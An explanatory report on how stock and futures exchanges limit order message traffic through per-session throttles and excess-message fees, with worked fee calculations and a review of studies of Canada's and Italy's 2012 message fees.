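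Euronext checks that firms use the cheaper sessions for their intended purpose. If other business makes up more than 5% of the turnover on a market maker's session for company shares, Euronext charges the standard price. For bonds, it gives market makers free capacity based on how many bonds they have promised to quote. A firm that quotes up to 100 bonds receives 200 messages a second, and one that quotes more than 1,200 receives 1,800. This is a sensible way to set a quota because repricing more securities takes more messages. Small firms that do not make markets can choose a free package of up to 30 messages a second across all their sessions.

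Firms in Hong Kong can also apply for more throttles, and HKEX has offered monthly subscriptions and a scheme called Throttle-On-Demand. On its separate gateway for mainland Chinese shares, HKEX listed an additional throttle for either a one-off HK$50,000 plus HK$960 a month, or a subscription of HK$2,000 a month, so buying becomes cheaper after about four years.

Selling capacity has an advantage over giving every firm the same limit, because the firms that value speed most will pay for it. The exchange earns money from raising the limit, so it has little reason to refuse as long as its systems can cope. A throttle sold this way is therefore not a fixed judgement about how many messages are too many.

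### What European and Indian rules require

The European Commission's 2017 regulation on trading venues, known as RTS 7, requires exchanges in the European Union to use throttles, which limit the number of orders each member may send per second. An exchange must also have enough capacity for at least twice the highest number of messages per second it has recorded in the past five years. Throttles lower these peaks, which also limits how much capacity the exchange has to build.

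The regulation requires a limit on each member, but most throttles apply to each session, and a large firm can open hundreds of sessions. In May 2026, Eurex raised the maximum number of sessions per participant from 600 to 700. If all 700 were of the fastest type, one firm could send 175,000 transactions a second. Eurex also limits how many sessions can connect to one part of its system at once, but it temporarily raised one of these limits from 80 to 100 in September, when trading in a popular option increased (Eurex, 2026).

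An exchange can make a firm's sessions share an allowance, so that opening more of the sessions in a package adds no capacity. A footnote in Wiener Börse's *Xetra T7 Connectivity Pricelist* (2026) sets shared limits for small packages in Vienna: a package of five sessions may send 20 transactions a second in total, and a package of ten may send 60.

The Commission also requires controls within trading firms. RTS 6, its companion regulation for firms that trade by algorithm, requires them to limit the number of messages they send to an order book, counting new orders, changes and cancellations. They must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat automatically. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This can stop a program that repeats a mistake too slowly to trigger the exchange's throttle. However, each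 firm decides how strict its limits are.

India instead uses a message rate to trigger a registration requirement. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India issued *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, a circular about small investors who trade through their brokers' software interfaces. Investors who write their own algorithm must register it with the exchange, through their broker, if it sends more orders per second than a set threshold. The exchanges' implementing standards of May 2025 set the initial threshold at 10 orders per second. After several delays, the framework became compulsory for all brokers in April 2026.

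The threshold of ten orders a second is too low to protect a modern exchange from overload, but it separates investors who automate a few trades from those whose programs deserve closer attention. Investors can exceed it after registering, and the exchange can then identify which algorithm generated the orders. The test is crude because a harmful strategy can trade slowly, but it spares thousands of small investors from having to register.

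### The American market access rule

Little direct evidence exists on how throttles affect trading conditions, partly because exchanges adjust them often and most firms never reach them. The nearest natural experiment comes from the United States, where some brokers used to let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. This saved time, but a customer's faulty program could flood the market with orders or run up losses that the broker could not pay.

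The SEC ended the practice with its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in November 2010 and phased in during 2011. The rule requires brokers to check each order before it reaches the exchange and to block orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit, that look like errors because of their price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The checks take time, so they slowed the customers who had avoided them.

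*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain, Shkilko and Sokolov, 2021) found that liquidity improved after the change. A likely explanation is that adverse selection fell. If the rule slowed traders who had been racing to accept market makers' outdated offers, market makers had more time to cancel those offers and could quote narrower spreads.

A throttle is unlikely to have the same effect. The American checks delayed every order from the affected customers, including a single order aimed at an outdated offer. A throttle would not delay that order, because it takes effect only when a firm sends many messages in a short time. The firm most likely to do so for ordinary reasons is a market maker changing its prices. The American rule may therefore have helped market makers cancel outdated offers before others could trade on them, while a tight throttle would make them more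 likely to cancel too late.

Besides slowing traders down, the rule blocked some erroneous orders and limited how much risk a customer could take, and either change might have made others more willing to trade. Markets were also turbulent in the second half of 2011, which makes the effect of any rule from that period harder to isolate. The study is good evidence that slowing some fast traders need not harm liquidity, but it does not show how many messages a second an exchange should allow.

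## Charging for excess messages

Many exchanges also charge for messages above an allowance, so a firm can exceed it if it thinks the extra messages are worth the fee. The fee depends on which messages the exchange counts, how many are free and whether trades earn a larger allowance. Most of these fee programmes favour market makers, and some exchanges have dropped theirs because they charged so few firms.

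### From a flat charge to a weighted score

The simplest fee is a flat charge on each message above a free allowance. If a firm sends *N* messages, the allowance is *A* and the charge is *f*, the firm owes

*f* × (*N* − *A*)

whenever *N* is larger than *A*. With 50,000 free messages and a charge of 1 cent, a firm that sends 60,000 pays 100 euros. (Canada's 2012 fee had no fixed price per message, because a regulator used it to divide its costs among firms in proportion to their messages.)

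A flat charge is the same whether or not the messages lead to trades. EBS, CME Group's currency market, instead charges a firm for quotes above a monthly maximum only if its quotes at the best price both trade too rarely and disappear too quickly (CME Group, *EBS Market Messaging Efficiency Program (MEP)*, 2024).

More often, the exchange grants *R* free messages for each of the firm's *T* trades. The fee is then

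*f* × (*N* − *R* × *T*)

With 100 free messages per trade, a firm that makes 500 trades and sends 60,000 messages again owes 100 euros, but one more trade would save it 1 euro. Italy's 2012 fee was of this kind, and it rose in steps with the ratio.

The right value of *R* depends on what people trade. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a set price, and one share may have hundreds of options with different set prices and expiry dates. When the share's price changes, market makers reprice them all, though few may trade that day. In 2009, the options market NYSE Arca proposed a fee for firms with at least 10,000 orders per trade, exempting orders that improved on the best price (Federal Register, 2009). A later proposal set the threshold at 500,000 messages per trade and applied only to firms averaging more than 50 million messages a day (Justia, 2024). It also counted quotes,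 changes and cancellations, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable.

A weighted score allows some messages to count for more than others. If a firm sends *n*₁ messages of one type with weight *w*₁, *n*₂ of another with weight *w*₂, and so on, it owes

*f* × (*w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … − *R* × *T*)

### Orders far from the best price

In June 2012, Nasdaq began charging a weighted fee on share orders. The weights rose with an order's distance from the best price on any American exchange (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2012). ICE, which runs markets in commodity futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date), uses a similar scale (ICE, 2025). It measures distance in ticks, the smallest permitted price steps. For Brent crude oil, a tick is one cent a barrel.

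| Weight | Nasdaq shares | ICE Brent crude futures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 0.20% away | Up to 10 ticks away |
| 1 | 0.20% to 0.99% | 11 to 14 ticks |
| 2 | 1.00% to 1.99% | 15 to 20 ticks |
| 3 | 2.00% or more | More than 20 ticks |

Nasdaq divided the weighted total by the number of orders that traded at least in part, and charged firms whose monthly ratio exceeded 100. In its example, a firm enters 10 million orders at the best price and 5 million at 1.5% away, and 90,000 of them trade. The orders at the best price count for zero points and the others for 2 points each, which makes 10 million points and a ratio of 111. A ratio of 100 would be 9 million points, so the firm pays half a cent on each of the 1 million points above that, or $5,000.

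Above a ratio of 1,000, the rate doubled to 1 cent on the entire excess. With the same 10 million points, a firm with 10,000 executed orders would have owed $45,000, and a firm with 9,999 would have owed about $90,000. This gave a firm just above the threshold a strong reason to make one more trade.

ICE divides its score by the number of contracts traded to get a ratio, but only on days when a firm's orders exceed 250,000 in Brent or 100,000 in most other products. A firm whose ratio exceeds 100 on seven or more days in a month pays $1,000, and the charge rises by $1,000 for each consecutive month. A firm pays $2,000 for each day its ratio is 500 or more.

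Until 2011, ICE used a plain order-to-trade ratio. An ICE executive said in Finextra's *ICE says new HFT policy 'highly effective'* that the exchange changed it because a plain ratio treated an order near the best price, which helps other traders, the same as one far outside the market. That is a good reason to weight orders by distance, but weighting by distance alone does not address rapid cancellation. Nasdaq said it was concerned about floods of rapidly cancelled orders, yet its formula did not measure how long an order lasted, so a firm could enter and cancel ten million orders at the best price without raising its score.

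### CME Group's daily benchmarks

Under CME Group's *Messaging Efficiency Program* (2025), changing an order scores 1 point and cancelling one scores 3 between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. Chicago time, and a tenth as much at other hours. New orders score nothing, but an order that must trade at once and fails to do so scores the same as a cancellation. Changing an order therefore scores fewer points than cancelling it and entering another, and it also saves a message.

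CME Group divides the day's score by the number of contracts the firm traded and compares the result with a benchmark. The benchmark is stricter for firms that send more messages, and firms that send 50,000 or fewer in a product group are exempt. The table gives examples for the first quarter of 2026 from CME Group's *Globex Futures & Options Messaging Efficiency Program*.

| Futures | 50,001–100,000 messages | 100,001–150,000 | Over 150,000 |
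|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month SOFR (American interest rates) | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| E-mini S&P 500 (American shares) | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Corn | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Nikkei 225 in dollars (Japanese shares) | 360 | 240 | 120 |

Suppose a firm sends 60,000 new orders, 50,000 changes and 50,000 cancellations in S&P 500 futures during the day and trades 10,000 contracts. It scores 200,000 points, so its ratio is 20, above the benchmark of 15. With 10,000 fewer changes, its ratio would have been 19, but it would have passed because the benchmark for 150,000 messages is 30.

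CME Group charges a firm $1,000 per product group for each day its ratio exceeds the benchmark, however large the excess. It waives one charge a month for each product group, and waives them all if the firm's ratio for the whole month meets the benchmark. Neither waiver covers a day on which the ratio was more than six times the benchmark. A firm can also ask for a waiver if it had a compelling reason to send so many messages.

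Because the charge is fixed, a firm that has already incurred it can send more messages that day at no extra cost. CME Group therefore has a second threshold for extreme cases. A session that sends more than 1 million messages in a product group in a day, with a ratio above 500, may face a $10,000 charge and disconnection. The usual firm-wide threshold is 10 million messages. In January 2026, CME Group tightened the firm-wide threshold for SOFR futures to 5 million messages and a ratio of 50.

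CME Group may exempt market makers from the ordinary benchmarks, but not from the extreme threshold. It sets separate benchmarks, ranging from 6,000 to 50,000 quotes per contract traded, for messages that carry many option quotes.

### Eurex's moving limit

Eurex's fee, which dates from December 2013 according to Eurex's *Excessive System Usage Fee*, is closer to a price per message. Eurex calculates a new limit every day for each firm and product. A fuller account, Eurex's *Excessive System Usage Fee* (2025), gives the formula:

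limit = volume allowance + floor × volatility factor

The volume allowance gives a firm free messages for every contract it trades. In Eurex's worked example, the firm gets 100 messages per contract if its order was waiting in the book, but only 25 if it accepted someone else's offer. Eurex makes this distinction for share-index and bond futures.

The floor is the minimum message allowance a firm receives even if it trades nothing. A market maker gets a higher floor if it quotes for longer, quotes more contracts and keeps its spreads narrower. The volatility factor raises the floor further, up to fourfold, when prices swing more.

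The market maker in the example has a volume allowance of 85,000 and a floor of 495,000 on a calm day, so its limit is 580,000. It sends 1.5 million messages.

| Excess, relative to the limit | Messages | Charge per message | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 290,000 | €0.05 | €14,500 |
| Next 50% | 290,000 | €0.10 | €29,000 |
| Above 100% | 340,000 | €0.25 | €85,000 |
| Total | 920,000 | | €128,500 |

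If the volatility factor had been 2, the limit would have been 1,075,000 and the fee would have been only €21,250. A firm with the same trades and messages but a floor of 250,000 would have owed €232,625 on the calm day. Each additional contract that the market maker in the example traded through a waiting order would cut its bill by €42.50, which may be more than it could expect to earn on the contract.

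Eurex charges a firm only if it exceeds its limits in a product on at least four days in a month, and then charges for all of those days. Three days like the one in the example would be free, but a fourth would bring a bill of €514,000. Firms can track their use of the limit through reports that Eurex issues about every half hour.

### Cancelling before an auction

NYSE Arca opens and closes share trading with auctions that match orders at a single price. Before each auction, it publishes the imbalance between buy and sell orders. A firm that cancels a large order at the last moment can mislead other traders and leave them little time to react, so in August 2025 NYSE Arca began to weight cancelled shares by when they were cancelled. The weight rises from 1 at the start of the period to 10 just before the auction.

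The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2025) gives the calculation. If a firm cancels *C* shares in a month, which come to *W* after weighting, and trades *E* shares, it owes

(*W* / *E*) × (*C* − *E*) / 100,000

dollars for that auction, up to $500,000 a month. The fee applies if *W* / *E* is at least 25 and the firm cancels an average of at least 500,000 shares a day.

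In the filing's example, a firm trades 7 million shares at the close, cancels 100 million, and owes a fee of $31,045. It cancels 50 million of those shares almost an hour before the auction and another 5 million about a minute before it. The 5 million count for nearly as much as the 50 million. Because cancellations appear twice in the formula, a firm that cancelled twice as many shares at the same times would owe about $128,900, more than four times as much.

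The formula divides by zero for a firm that trades nothing. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Adjusts Ratio Threshold Auction Fee* (2026) reports that NYSE Arca fixed this in June 2026. Nasdaq had avoided the problem by treating such a firm as if one of its orders had traded.

### Higher fees for fast accounts in China

China's stock exchanges use message counts to decide which accounts may face higher fees. Under rules in force since 7 July 2025, the Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing exchanges treat an account as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second or at least 20,000 in one day. The national regulator's 2024 rules on program trading allow exchanges to charge these accounts higher trading fees and to add other charges, such as a cancellation fee. The rules let the exchanges decide the rates.

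An account that trades on all 20,000 of its orders is therefore as high-frequency as one that cancels them all. The test is easy to apply, and a firm cannot pass it by making extra trades, but it gives little indication of whether the messages were useful.

### When hardly anyone pays

Nasdaq expected little revenue from its 2012 fee and hoped that firms would change their behaviour so that nobody had to pay. It abolished the fee in May 2025. It said in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2025) that the fee had applied to few firms and had not deterred inefficient orders. NYSE Arca dropped its fee on displayed orders a few months later. It too said that very few firms had paid, but added that firms had changed how they entered orders since the fee began.

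Few payments could mean that a fee works very well or that its threshold is too high to matter. Telling which would require the affected firms' message counts from before and after the fee took effect, and neither exchange's filing gives them. Nasdaq's admission deserves some weight, since an exchange has little reason to call its own policy a failure.

A fee can also be too low compared with the profit from sending messages. Some firms on Eurex began sending an order after receiving only the first bytes of a packet of market data. If the rest of the packet showed no opportunity, they turned the order into a harmless request before it had fully left their machines. According to an account hosted by Nodal Exchange (2021), changes to Eurex's fee helped only temporarily before the traffic became a load problem. Being first was presumably worth more than the fee.

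### Fees compared with throttles

In the previous section's repricing example, a throttle delayed 140 of a market maker's 240 price changes and put up to 280 euros at risk. At Eurex's lowest rate for excess messages, 5 cents each, sending all 240 would cost 12 euros. Under a fee, the market maker would pay and update its prices immediately, while another firm with less urgent messages might not send them.

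A fee does not stop a faulty program, however. CME Group reports a breach the next day and bills the firm at the end of the second month after the breach. By then the burst of messages is over, and the people it delayed receive no compensation.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a price controls a harmful activity better than a limit does. An exchange choosing between a message fee and a message limit must set its rule before it knows how valuable messages will be to traders on a given day. If it charges a fee, it can't be sure how many messages traders will send. It can cap the number with a limit, but the limit will still apply on days when additional messages would be worth far more than the harm they cause.

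Let *q* be the number of messages per second, in thousands. Suppose the next thousand are worth *a* + *θ* − *bq* to the firms that send them and cause *c* + *dq* of harm to everyone else. The random term *θ* has mean zero and variance *σ*², and only the firms know its value when they decide how many messages to send. The exchange sets either the fee or the limit that would be best on an average day.

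If messages turn out to be more valuable than expected, firms that face a fee send *θ*/*b* thousand more per second. Firms gain from sending them, but the harm grows too. Averaged over all possible surprises, the advantage of the fee over the limit is

*σ*² × (*b* − *d*) / (2*b*²)

So the fee is better if the value of an additional message to its sender falls faster than its harm to others rises (*b* larger than *d*), and the limit is better if the harm rises faster. Suppose *b* is 2 and *σ* is 4, with values in euros. The fee is then better by 3 euros a second if *d* is 0.5, and the limit is better by 16 euros a second if *d* is 10.

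Over a whole day, the harm from messages probably rises gradually. Twice as many messages need roughly twice as much storage and processing, so each message adds about the same load, and a fee is appropriate. Within a fraction of a second, the harm can rise sharply because extra messages cause no delay until they exceed the gateway's capacity, so a throttle is better over such short periods.

Delays also harm other traders more when prices are moving, which is when firms most want to send messages. This reduces the fee's advantage by a further *k*/*b*, where *k* is the covariance between the value of messages and the harm they do, a measure of how much the two rise together.

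Real fees and throttles are cruder than those in this model. A firm that pays by ratio does not know what a message costs until it knows how much it will trade. CME Group's fixed charge makes most messages free and a few very expensive. Throttles usually give sessions of the same type the same capacity, even if one firm needs that capacity much more than another.

Exchanges can also misjudge how many messages firms need. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Eurex raised the parameters behind its fee so that firms could keep trading and making markets (*Recalibration of the Order to Trade Ratio*, 2022). It adjusted them again for about two weeks during the banking turmoil of March 2023 (*Amendments to the parameters for the calculation of the Order-to-Trade Ratio*, 2023). The volatility factor was supposed to raise limits automatically in turbulent markets, but evidently did not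 raise them enough.

Exchanges use both throttles and excess-message fees because congestion and total traffic are different problems. A session limited to 250 messages a second could send 7.65 million in an 8.5-hour day without breaching its throttle. That is 13 times the daily limit in Eurex's example, so the fee would be very large if it happened often. A burst of 12,000 messages in 50 milliseconds would use only 2% of that limit and could incur no fee, but the throttle would stop most of it. Eurex does not charge for messages that its gateway rejects, which never reach the order book.

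## Canada's 2012 message fee

On 1 April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging firms for every message they sent to a stock exchange. The fee was meant to recover the cost of supervising trading, and the regulator set no target for message traffic. Two groups of economists studied the change using records that identified the trader behind each message. Both found that fast traders sent far fewer messages and that spreads widened. However, they had only one event to study, and it affected every Canadian exchange on the same day.

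### How the regulator divided its bill

The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC) was a non-profit body that monitored trading on all the country's stock exchanges. Until April 2012, it paid for this by charging firms according to how many shares they traded. From then on, IIROC (2012) charged for its surveillance technology in proportion to each firm's messages, and for its other monitoring costs in proportion to each firm's trades. It expected 85% of firms to pay less and 15% to pay more.

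If the technology costs *C* in a month and a firm sends *n* of the *N* messages, the firm owes

*C* × *n* / *N*

Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, put *C* at about 850,000 Canadian dollars a month and *N* at about 3.3 billion, or 0.026 cents a message. A firm that sent a tenth of the messages would owe $85,000. If it halved its messages and nobody else changed, it would owe about $44,700, and the other firms would pay the difference. If every firm halved its messages, each would owe the same amount as before.

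The price per message therefore falls in busy months. That makes sense for dividing a fixed bill, but a fee meant to relieve congestion would rise in those months.

No firm could know the price in advance, because it depended on how many messages other firms sent that month, and the first bills came in early May. Malinova and colleagues argue that this uncertainty made the fee look more threatening than it was. IIROC did not publish monthly message totals, and if a few of the heaviest senders withdrew, the remaining firms would have to cover their share.

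Firms had some warning, however. IIROC had published the design for comment on 30 November 2010, according to Mondaq's *IIROC requests comments on proposed rate by revenue fee model*, and it sent them sample invoices before the fee began. Even so, an executive at Getco, a large electronic market maker, said that some firms had not expected to owe so much for messages (Flanagan 2012, *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*). A Morgan Stanley executive said high-frequency traders were paying less than some people had expected.

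### A small fee and a larger one

The price for April turned out to be about 0.022 cents a message. The average trader in Malinova and colleagues' most message-intensive group sent 250,000 messages a day and made 5,000 trades. That trader would have paid $55 a day in message fees, or 1.1 cents per trade. For comparison, the Toronto Stock Exchange paid traders a rebate of at least 62 cents when a waiting order for 200 shares traded.

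The charge on trades changed by more. Malinova and colleagues estimate that a 200-share trade cost 2.2 cents under the old system, and it cost about 5.5 cents under the new one. The trade charge therefore accounted for three-quarters of the extra 4.4 cents per trade that this trader paid. This split is approximate because the estimate of the old charge uses figures from 2009–2010. The charge fell for large trades, from about 11 cents to 5.5 for 1,000 shares.

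Studies of the Canadian message fee therefore measure the combined effect of two changes. A market maker with many small trades would have had reason to quote less even if messages had remained free.

### What happened in Toronto

Malinova and colleagues used March and April 2012 records from the Toronto exchange, which handled about 62% of Canadian share trading by value. Their sample was 248 companies from the exchange's broadest index. Each message carried a code for a broker's trading desk or for a client with direct access to the exchange.

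Malinova and colleagues classified 94 of the 3,516 codes as message-intensive because these were in the top 5% both for total messages and for messages per trade. This group sent 82% of all messages and did 74% of its trading through waiting orders, which suggests that many of its members were market makers. Another 125 codes belonged to desks that handled orders from small (retail) investors, identified by their use of a trading venue where only retail investors could send orders for immediate execution. The last group, institutions, was the 109 codes that had built or unwound a position of more than $25 million in at least one stock.

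To estimate the fee's effect on a measure such as the spread, they used the equation

*y* = *αE* + *βV* + *δ*

where *E* is 0 in March and 1 in April, *V* is an index of expected swings in American share prices, and *δ* is a constant for each company. The estimated effect is *α*. Unlike a difference-in-differences equation, this one has no term for an unaffected group.

They also estimated the effect in two steps, first measuring how much the fee reduced message-intensive traffic and then how much the spread widened as that traffic fell. The logarithm of the group's messages fell by 0.29, and each fall of 1 in that logarithm was associated with a spread 1.69 basis points wider. Multiplying the two gives 0.49 basis points, the same as the direct estimate of *α*. This method expresses the result per message but depends on the same assumption, that only the fee made April different.

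Total messages fell from 20.0 million a day in March to 14.6 million in April. Message-intensive traders sent 31% fewer, and everyone else sent about 4% fewer. The draft's abstract describes a 30% drop in "trades, quotes, and cancellations" combined, most of which are quotes and cancellations. Trades alone fell by about 10%, from 6.0 to 5.4 a minute in the average stock.

The average quoted spread, measured from its midpoint to one side, rose about 9%, from 6.4 to 7.0 basis points. The effective spread, the distance from the midpoint to the price at which trades occurred, rose by 0.35 basis points. Over the five minutes after a trade, the price moved 0.82 basis points further against the trader whose order had been waiting. On a $4,000 trade, that trader earned 14 cents more from the spread and lost 33 cents more to adverse selection. This would be expected if market makers updated their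 prices less often. The 14 cents is about three times the increase in the regulator's charges, so market makers did more than pass on the fee.

Institutions paid spreads 0.49 basis points wider on market orders. For retail investors the increase was 0.15 basis points, too small to distinguish from zero. Retail investors still lost, because they did 46% of their trading with limit orders and the price moved 0.94 basis points further against those orders. Their trades returned 3.9 basis points less when valued at the day's closing price. Institutions' returns on market orders rose by 5.2 basis points.

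### The results changed between versions

In a later version of the same paper, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (2018), Malinova, Park and Riordan reached a different conclusion about who paid, reporting in the abstract that retail investors' costs rose too.

| | 2013 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in messages | About 30% | 30% |
| Market-wide spread | Up 9% | Up 13% |
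| Effective spread paid by retail investors | No significant change | Up 9% |
| Institutions' market orders | Wider spreads, but higher returns by the close | Almost 29% more expensive |

The later version also found that 30% fewer of retail investors' aggressive orders, those meant to trade at once, did so.

Some of the differences come from better data. Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, write that the later version uses IIROC records, which cover every Canadian exchange, and identifies high-frequency traders by their speed. The 2013 draft covered one exchange and selected traders by their messages.

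The later version also switched to measuring institutions' costs by implementation shortfall, the difference between the average price an institution pays for a whole order and the price when the order began. In 2013 Malinova and colleagues could not calculate this because their data did not show when an institution had begun an order. They used the previous day's closing price in place of the starting price and found no significant effect.

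The 29% increase, or 4.9 basis points according to Korajczyk and Murphy, applies only to institutions that traded entirely with orders meant to trade at once. For institutions that also used waiting orders, the increase was 1.2 basis points and not statistically significant.

Both versions found fewer messages and wider spreads, so those results deserve the most confidence. The effect on retail investors is less certain. The later estimate is probably better because it covers more of the market, but it evidently depends on the data and on how one classifies traders. The institutional results are hard to compare because an institution can pay a wider spread and still gain if the price rises after it buys.

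### Large orders became cheaper

Korajczyk and Murphy studied the same fee but focused on institutions that traded at least $100,000 of a stock. IIROC gave them about 60 billion records from January 2012 to June 2013. They classified a trader as high-frequency if it typically cancelled its orders within 250 milliseconds, faster than a person can react, or if it sent at least 1,000 orders in the half-second after a scheduled daily announcement. They found 103 such traders and treated 68 of them as market makers because they placed similar amounts of buy and sell orders.

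High-frequency traders placed 21.4% fewer orders and made 21.6% fewer cancellations in the three months after the fee than in the three months before it. Their trades fell by 14.7%.

The study then asked how the cost of an institution's order depended on its size. The average order was worth about $720,000 and took three hours to complete in 118 separate trades. After the fee began, the fixed part of the cost rose by 3.0 basis points, which Korajczyk and Murphy attribute to wider spreads. The part that grew with the order's size became about 15% smaller. For an order worth *S* dollars, the total cost changed by

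3.0 − 0.98 × ln(*S* / 100,000)

basis points. An order for $500,000 cost 1.4 basis points more, or about $71. An order for $10 million cost 1.5 basis points less, which saved about $1,500. The two effects cancelled out at $2.1 million. Only 7% of the orders were larger than that, but they made up about 45% of the value of all the orders studied.

Korajczyk and Murphy call the second effect a fall in price impact, whereas Malinova and colleagues found that price impact rose. Malinova and colleagues measured how far the price moved in the five minutes after a single trade, while Korajczyk and Murphy measured how much more an institution paid per dollar when its whole order was larger. Prices could move further after each trade and still rise less over a large order.

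This could happen if high-frequency traders compete with large orders. Suppose a fund is buying $10 million of a share over several hours. A market maker that has sold to the fund wants to buy the shares back. It may notice the fund's demand and raise its prices. In the average share, the busiest high-frequency market maker unwound 32% of a moderate position within 15 minutes when a large order was under way, and 22% otherwise. A message fee makes it more expensive to keep changing prices in response to the fund. But these figures come from the whole period, so they are not evidence that the fee changed this behaviour.

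Korajczyk and Murphy also divided institutions into three groups by how well their earlier trades had done. Price impact fell by about 28% for the most successful third and 10% for the middle third, with no significant change for the rest. High-frequency traders gain most from detecting a well-informed buyer, so the most successful institutions should benefit most if detection becomes harder. A general change in market conditions would be less likely to produce this pattern.

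### One date and no comparison group

Malinova and colleagues had 10,408 observations from only 42 trading days, divided between a month before the fee and a month after. They accounted for shocks that hit all shares on the same day, but not for a whole month that was unusual in ways the American volatility index did not capture.

In Toronto, the average share's daily trading value fell from $19.3 million in March to $14.7 million in April. This 24% drop was nearly as large as the 30% fall in messages. The average value traded per message hardly changed, at $267 in March and $263 in April. It should have risen if the fee had made traders send fewer messages for the same amount of trading. However, the number of messages per trade fell from about 34 to 28. The fee may therefore explain only part of the fall in messages, although it could also have caused some of the fall in trading.

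All Canadian exchanges started the fee together, so none could serve as a comparison group. Malinova and colleagues had no matching data for the United States, but they cite a chart of American message traffic that shows no notable drop in April. Comparing the Toronto and New York trading of Canadian companies listed in both cities could have taught them more. If a company's spread widened in Toronto but not in New York, the fee would be a more likely cause. That comparison would still be imperfect, because many of the same firms make markets in both countries.

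The data also end on 30 April, before any firm had received a bill, so the study measures the response to a fee of unknown size. Firms that feared a high fee might have returned once they saw the actual one. Korajczyk and Murphy's study covers a longer period and still finds about 20% fewer high-frequency messages over three months. Their results on institutional costs also hold over all 18 months of data. Malinova and colleagues cite another study, of the smaller exchange Chi-X, that found wider spreads over 19 months.

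Based on the two studies, the fee likely reduced the number of messages high-frequency traders sent and widened spreads, but the size of each effect is uncertain. Neither study tested whether quote stuffing became rarer, and fewer messages alone do not prove that it did.

### The fee under CIRO

IIROC merged with the regulator of mutual fund dealers on 1 January 2023 to form what is now the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO). CIRO's *Integrated Fee Model* (2025), in force since 1 April 2025, keeps the separate charges for messages and trades. CIRO bills firms monthly for the previous month and states the price per message on the invoice, so firms still learn the exact price only after sending the messages. They now have years of past invoices to guide them.

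CIRO first divides its technology costs among the exchanges according to their message traffic, then charges the firms that trade on each one. An exchange with little traffic pays a minimum of $4,800 a month, including $1,200 for messages. If traders sent it only a million messages a month, they would pay 0.12 cents for each, more than five times the April 2012 price, unless the exchange chose to cover the shortfall. The Morgan Stanley executive warned in 2012 that the new fees might discourage trading on smaller exchanges.

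Official market makers used to receive a 70% discount on the trade charge, but not on the message charge. CIRO proposed ending this discount in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CIRO's Proposed Integrated Fee Model*, and the final revisions to the 2025 model did not restore it. The further changes CIRO proposed for April 2026 in its *Approved Person Fees Component Within the Annual Fee* (2025) concerned fees for firms' registered staff.

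## Italy's 2012 order-to-trade fee

On 2 April 2012, the day after Canada's message fee began, the Milan stock exchange started charging firms that entered too many orders for each trade. Because the fee applied to only one exchange, economists could compare Italian shares with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. One study found that the order book became much thinner, and another found that the fee made no meaningful difference. These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different things.

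### A fee with a low ceiling

The exchange calculated each firm's ratio every day and charged for orders above 100 per trade.

| Orders per trade | Charge for each excess order |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | None |
| 100 to 500 | 1 cent |
| 500 to 1,000 | 2 cents |
| Above 1,000 | 2.5 cents |

No firm paid more than 1,000 euros a day in order-to-trade fees. The exchange counted every new order a firm entered, for itself or for a client, across the 250 or so shares on its main market, so a firm could offset many orders in one share with trades in others. For very thinly traded shares, the threshold was 40 orders per trade.

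Suppose a firm enters 200,000 orders in a day and makes 500 trades, a ratio of 400. Its trades entitle it to 50,000 free orders, so the exchange charges 1 cent for each of the other 150,000. That comes to 1,500 euros, which the cap reduces to 1,000. The firm reaches the cap at 150,000 orders, so the last 50,000 add nothing to its fee, and another million that day would also be free.

The cap also made the higher rates irrelevant to active firms, so the fee did least to deter the largest volumes of orders. At a ratio of 500, a firm owed 4 euros per trade and reached the cap at 250 trades.

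### Ratios before and after

In *Il trading ad alta frequenza* (Caivano, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2012), staff of the regulator Consob calculated the order-to-trade ratios of roughly 90 firms in April, May, August and October 2011. The median was between 1 and 2 in each month. Seven firms averaged more than 100, and the highest averaged 1,947.

The study then covered 1 April to 8 May 2012. Friederich and Payne describe a collapse in the daily average, which had ranged from 30 to 200 and was 10 or less under the fee. If the fee had applied in 2011, firms would have owed a total of between about €25,600 and €55,200 a month, with three firms owing most of it. The total for April 2012 was about €4,000.

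The study's chart of daily averages has no data for November 2011 to March 2012, so the ratios may have started to fall before the fee took effect. The exchange published its new prices on 23 February, and some firms could have adjusted their trading programs in March.

A fall in the average ratio is also weak evidence about the number of orders. If the daily figure is a simple average across firms, as it seems to be, one firm with a ratio of 1,947 adds about 22 to it, even if the firm sends few orders. Friederich and Payne counted changes at the five best buying and selling prices. After adjusting for volatility and company size, they found that these changes became more frequent in Italian shares after the fee, but increased more in similar shares elsewhere. The gap between the two increases was about 12% of the Italian level before the fee.

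High-frequency traders did not leave the market either. Caivano and colleagues identified ten such firms, whose share of trading by value averaged 12.8% between January 2011 and August 2012 and was above 14% in April 2012.

### Thinner order books

Friederich and Payne studied 51 Italian companies whose shares made up 93.6% of trading in Italian shares in 2012. They paired each one with a French, German, Spanish, Dutch or Belgian company that had a similar market value and a similar value of shares traded. They compared the two groups from February to May 2012 using difference-in-differences.

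| Measure | Milan exchange | All electronic exchanges combined |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | No significant change | No significant change |
| Depth at the best prices | Down 20% | Down 12% |
| Depth over five price levels | Down 30% | Not measured |
| Price impact | Up 45% | Not measured |
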